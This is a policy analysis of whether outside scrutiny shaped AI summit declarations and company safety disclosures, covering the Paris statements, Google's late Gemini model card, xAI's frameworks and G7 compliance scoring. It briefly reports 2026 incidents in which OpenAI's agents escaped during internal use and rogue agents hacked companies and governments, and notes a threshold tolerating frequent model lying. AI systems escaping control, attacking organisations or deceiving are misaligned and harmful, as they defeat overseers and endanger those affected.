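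The last test is to look at similar cases that nobody scrutinised, or at scrutiny that changed nothing, as with the 2025 statement. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the newsletter leaked a draft the week before the summit, and that Stuart Russell called its silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The final text was identical to the leaked one. Dozens of governments had probably already agreed the wording, and reopening it for one critic would have meant reopening it for all of them.

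A little arithmetic shows why wording is worth more than a shared aim:

odds of influence after seeing the clause = odds before × P(clause if there was influence) / P(clause if there wasn't)

An organisation learns very little about its own influence when it gets exactly what everybody wanted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was a 20% chance that officials acted on a submission, which is odds of 0.25. A popular clause might have a 90% chance of appearing if they did and a 60% chance if they didn't. Its appearance would raise the odds to 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. Suppose instead that the clause repeats an unusual phrase from the submission, with a 30% chance of appearing if officials used the submission and a 1% chance otherwise. The odds would then rise to 0.25 × 0.3 / 0.01 = 7.5, a probability of 88%.

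### What two organisations asked for before Paris

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) made four requests before the 2025 summit. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made many more. Some of them, such as live demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and a joint model test by two national institutes, would not necessarily be mentioned in a declaration even if they happened. The table covers the requests that could have been granted in a joint text.

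| Request | From | Statement of February 2025 | Paris Call of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that the world needs common risk thresholds | CFG | Absent | Absent |
| Set interim thresholds and revise them | CFG | Absent | Absent |
| Agree on shared definitions | CFG | Absent | Partly: signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents |
| Create national regulators by the end of 2025 | CFG | Absent | Partly: refers to oversight by "competent national authorities", but nobody promises to create one |
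| Commit to new worldwide safety standards | FLI | Absent: "policy standards" is only a heading | Partly: a common framework, which common standards "would" support |
| Recognise loss of control as a serious risk | FLI | Absent | Met |
| Get large companies to accept outside evaluation | FLI | Absent | Partly: "where appropriate" |
| Set red lines, for example on self-replication | FLI | Absent | Absent |
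| Give the Seoul promises a basis in law | FLI | Absent: signatories only "note" them | Absent: cited as groundwork |
| Keep China in the discussion | FLI | Met: China signed | Absent |
| Found a public-interest AI body with a fund | FLI | Met: a platform and incubator | Absent |
| Name the hosts of future summits | FLI | Partly: lists coming events | Absent |

The 2025 statement included none of the nine safety requests in the upper part of the table. The three requests that fared better concerned participation, funding and scheduling. Even the fund is doubtful evidence of influence, because the French government had made public-interest AI a summit theme before FLI asked for the fund.

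The Paris Call meets one safety request in full and four others in part, though a stricter reader would give no credit for shared definitions. It omits other requests entirely, including thresholds and red lines, which would have barred companies from doing certain things.

Some of the improvement also comes from having fewer governments to satisfy, six by the more cautious count, compared with about sixty countries and international bodies in 2025.

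### Did the incidents do it?

The AI incidents of 2026 are the obvious alternative explanation. In the post that NDTV reproduced, Macron justified the meeting by saying that rapid progress brings real risks to collective security, and that "on l'a déjà vu" (we have already seen it). As background to the Call, BetaKit also cited attempts by rogue agents, some successful, to hack companies and governments.

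The clauses on shutdown and information sharing match the incidents best. The shutdown pledge covers internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents got out, and the signatories also wrote about sharing information on "AI control incidents". Neither shutdown nor incident reporting was among the main requests that CFG and FLI made for the 2025 summit, and the requests they favoured were left out.

But the incidents can't explain the whole initiative, because the Évian lunch took place on 17 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A dispute over access to American AI overshadowed that meeting. The Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had taken them offline to comply. According to KSAT, Macron called the measure "strictly nationalist" and pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. A government that fears losing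 access has a separate reason to want shared testing, since allies who trust the same tests have less excuse to cut each other off.

The company signatories also suggest a link to Évian. The leaders of eight of the ten had attended the lunch: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said afterwards that "the consensus was we need something", and producing it seems to have taken five months.

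The Call's closest precursor may be the statement of 21 September, which proposed an international institution that the Call left out. The statement's 22 signatory states also asked for common standards and shared reports of serious safety incidents, according to *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) on the French site Developpez.com. Both ideas reappear in the Call. Research organisations may have influenced the September statement, but then the same question of who influenced whom would arise about that statement, issued seven weeks earlier.

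The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy proposals can circulate for years until a problem, a political opening and a ready-made solution come together. On this model, the most favourable plausible account of the research organisations' work is that they kept evaluation and loss of control in circulation, and after the summer of 2026 officials could use ideas that specialists had already worked out. This account is hard to refute because it credits an organisation with influence no matter how long policy stays unchanged.

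### Google and the missing Gemini report

Companies are easier to study than summits, because anyone can check whether a document is online. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of the company's promises to the American government and at international summits. Transformer made the same charge, and argued that without a card nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model's safety at all.

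Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and a week after Nolan and Kahn's article. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager". Two days later, Gülen (2025) collected similar complaints in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*.

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Gülen explains that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at first "experimental". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series became generally available. That happened in mid-June, and Google published a longer report by the end of the month, so it was roughly on time by its own rules.

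The problem is that the rules let a company decide when a model stops being experimental, and therefore when its promise to report begins. Members of the public could already use the experimental model, so any risk to them existed regardless of its label.

The evidence suggests that the criticism led Google to publish the card somewhat earlier. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had told TechCrunch that a card would come when the model was generally available, but Google published one two months before general availability. However, Google had also moved the model from "experimental" to "preview" on 4 April, and may have planned a short card for that stage. The evidence that criticism affected the content is much weaker, since Google had committed to the fuller June report when it published the short card.

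On 29 August a group of British parliamentarians wrote to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They wanted the company to clarify what it had promised about deployment and government testing, and to publish a timetable for its safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians and four civil-society organisations.

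The letter led to a small disclosure. Google told Time magazine that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after releasing it publicly. In April, it had not told reporters whether any government had tested the model. The answer was embarrassing, so Google probably would not have volunteered it.

Later conduct is a better measure of change than any one reply. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the model card the same day. Public criticism is one possible reason. Another is that Google had signed the EU's Code of Practice that summer and had to prepare safety documentation anyway.

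### xAI and the companies that did nothing

At the Paris summit in February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised one within three months. The company missed the 10 May deadline without comment. The Midas Project pointed this out within days, and TechCrunch then reported it. xAI published the final framework on 20 August.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card. Such criticism is unusual between competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after releasing the model.

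In both cases the critics asked for a document and got one. Nobody can show that xAI would have stayed silent without the criticism, and it may have published two overdue documents on one day because it had been busy. The result is more discouraging, since the final framework was weaker than the draft xAI had offered before the criticism began, which included capability thresholds that the final version left out.

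These cases also mislead because they were chosen for their outcomes. A fairer sample is the nine Seoul signatories that had no framework when the Midas Project's tracker appeared. By December, only NVIDIA had published one that METR counted. That is a weak result after ten months of public naming, and the tracker may not have influenced NVIDIA's decision.

The numbers look better across the whole industry. International AI Safety Report's *Publication de la deuxième mise à jour clé du rapport international* (2025) reported that the number of AI companies with risk-management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remained uncertain. The growth must have come largely from companies outside the Seoul group, some of which were about to face European or Californian rules. For companies that nobody was grading, the law explains adoption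 at least as well as scrutiny does.

### How the G7 Research Group scores compliance

People monitored political promises long before AI became a summit topic. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which relies heavily on student analysts, has published annual reports on G7 promises since 1996. It picks priority commitments from each summit, often around twenty, and tracks them until the next summit.

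Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100

The Paris Call's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers could go through the same procedure. If, by November 2027, two of the six governments had opened new channels, three had announced plans and one had done nothing, the average would be (2 + 0 − 1) / 6, or about 0.17, which converts to 58%.

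The percentage gives half credit for partly kept promises, so it is not the share of promises kept. If all six governments announced plans and none opened a channel, they would still score 50%. The G7's long-run average is about three-quarters, which governments could reach by keeping half their promises fully and the other half partly.

The method has two strengths for assessing AI commitments. The analysts write an interpretation of each commitment before scoring it, and they generally count only what a government does after the summit. Under that rule, Finland, France and the Netherlands would get no credit for whistleblower channels that EU law already required. Wang and colleagues had no such rule when they scored the White House promises.

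But the score only measures whether a government acted after making a promise, so it can't show whether the promise, or monitoring by students in Toronto, caused the action. For example, a G7 government that promises to spend money already in its budget will score very well.

### Does monitoring raise compliance?

The G7 record can't show whether scrutiny changes what governments do, because the group scores only the commitments it monitors. The best available comparison is with the economic promises that leaders made between 1975 and 1989, before the annual reports began. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored those promises at an average of about 0.31 on a scale from −1 to +1. That converts to about 65%, below the later average of three-quarters. But the later reports cover many subjects besides economics, and a promise to cut inflation is harder to keep than a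 promise to support a health fund, which could explain most of the gap.

John Kirton and colleagues (2007) studied the G8's health promises and recommended clearer commitments with one-year deadlines. Their advice is more for the people who write promises than for those who monitor them.

Other fields have better comparisons. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once they appeared in the American government's annual report on it, and more likely still if they were on the report's watch list. But the monitor was a superpower that could cut off aid, which the Midas Project cannot do.

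In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), a study of 145 countries between 1975 and 2000, Emilie Hafner-Burton found that governments publicly shamed by campaigners and others for human rights abuses often improved some protections afterwards, but continued or even increased other abuses. Some seemed to use one to offset the other. An AI company could similarly publish a longer model card while giving its testers less time.

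Ratings have some effect on companies. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), found that American companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others, mainly in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap. The AI cases fit this pattern fairly well. Companies publish a model card when criticism gets loud, since writing one takes a few weeks of staff time. Delaying a profitable model costs far more, and there is no good example of a company doing so because a research organisation gave it a bad grade.

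### Writing to the rubric

Once a company knows the criteria it will be scored on, it can meet them without becoming any safer. Under xAI's final framework, for example, a model meets the loss-of-control threshold if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A rubric that rewards measurable thresholds would have to give this one some credit, even though it permits frequent lying.

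SaferAI's criteria have the same weakness. A company's lawyers could copy its competitors' best provisions in a week and score 51%, which would be the highest score in the industry, even if none of its engineers had read them.

Scrutiny can also do harm, as it did in medicine. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published heart surgery death rates for individual hospitals and surgeons. David Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that providers responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. Similarly, an AI company can keep a model out of an assessment by calling it experimental or a minor update, and Google's label kept a model out for a few weeks.

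Scrutiny also falls hardest on companies that disclose the most. A developer that publishes a 200-page system card gives critics much more to criticise than one that publishes nothing and gets a single bad headline. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, but the parliamentarians wrote only to Google. If managers conclude that disclosure attracts criticism, they will publish shorter cards.

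Graders can reduce these effects, though with some drawbacks. They could keep a few questions secret until the scoring is over, although companies would fairly complain that they couldn't prepare. They could mark a missing document more harshly than an honest bad result, which would at least reverse the incentive to withhold documents. The best option would be to check a company's conduct against its framework after a release, as an auditor would. That requires access to the company's records, and so far the companies decide who gets it.
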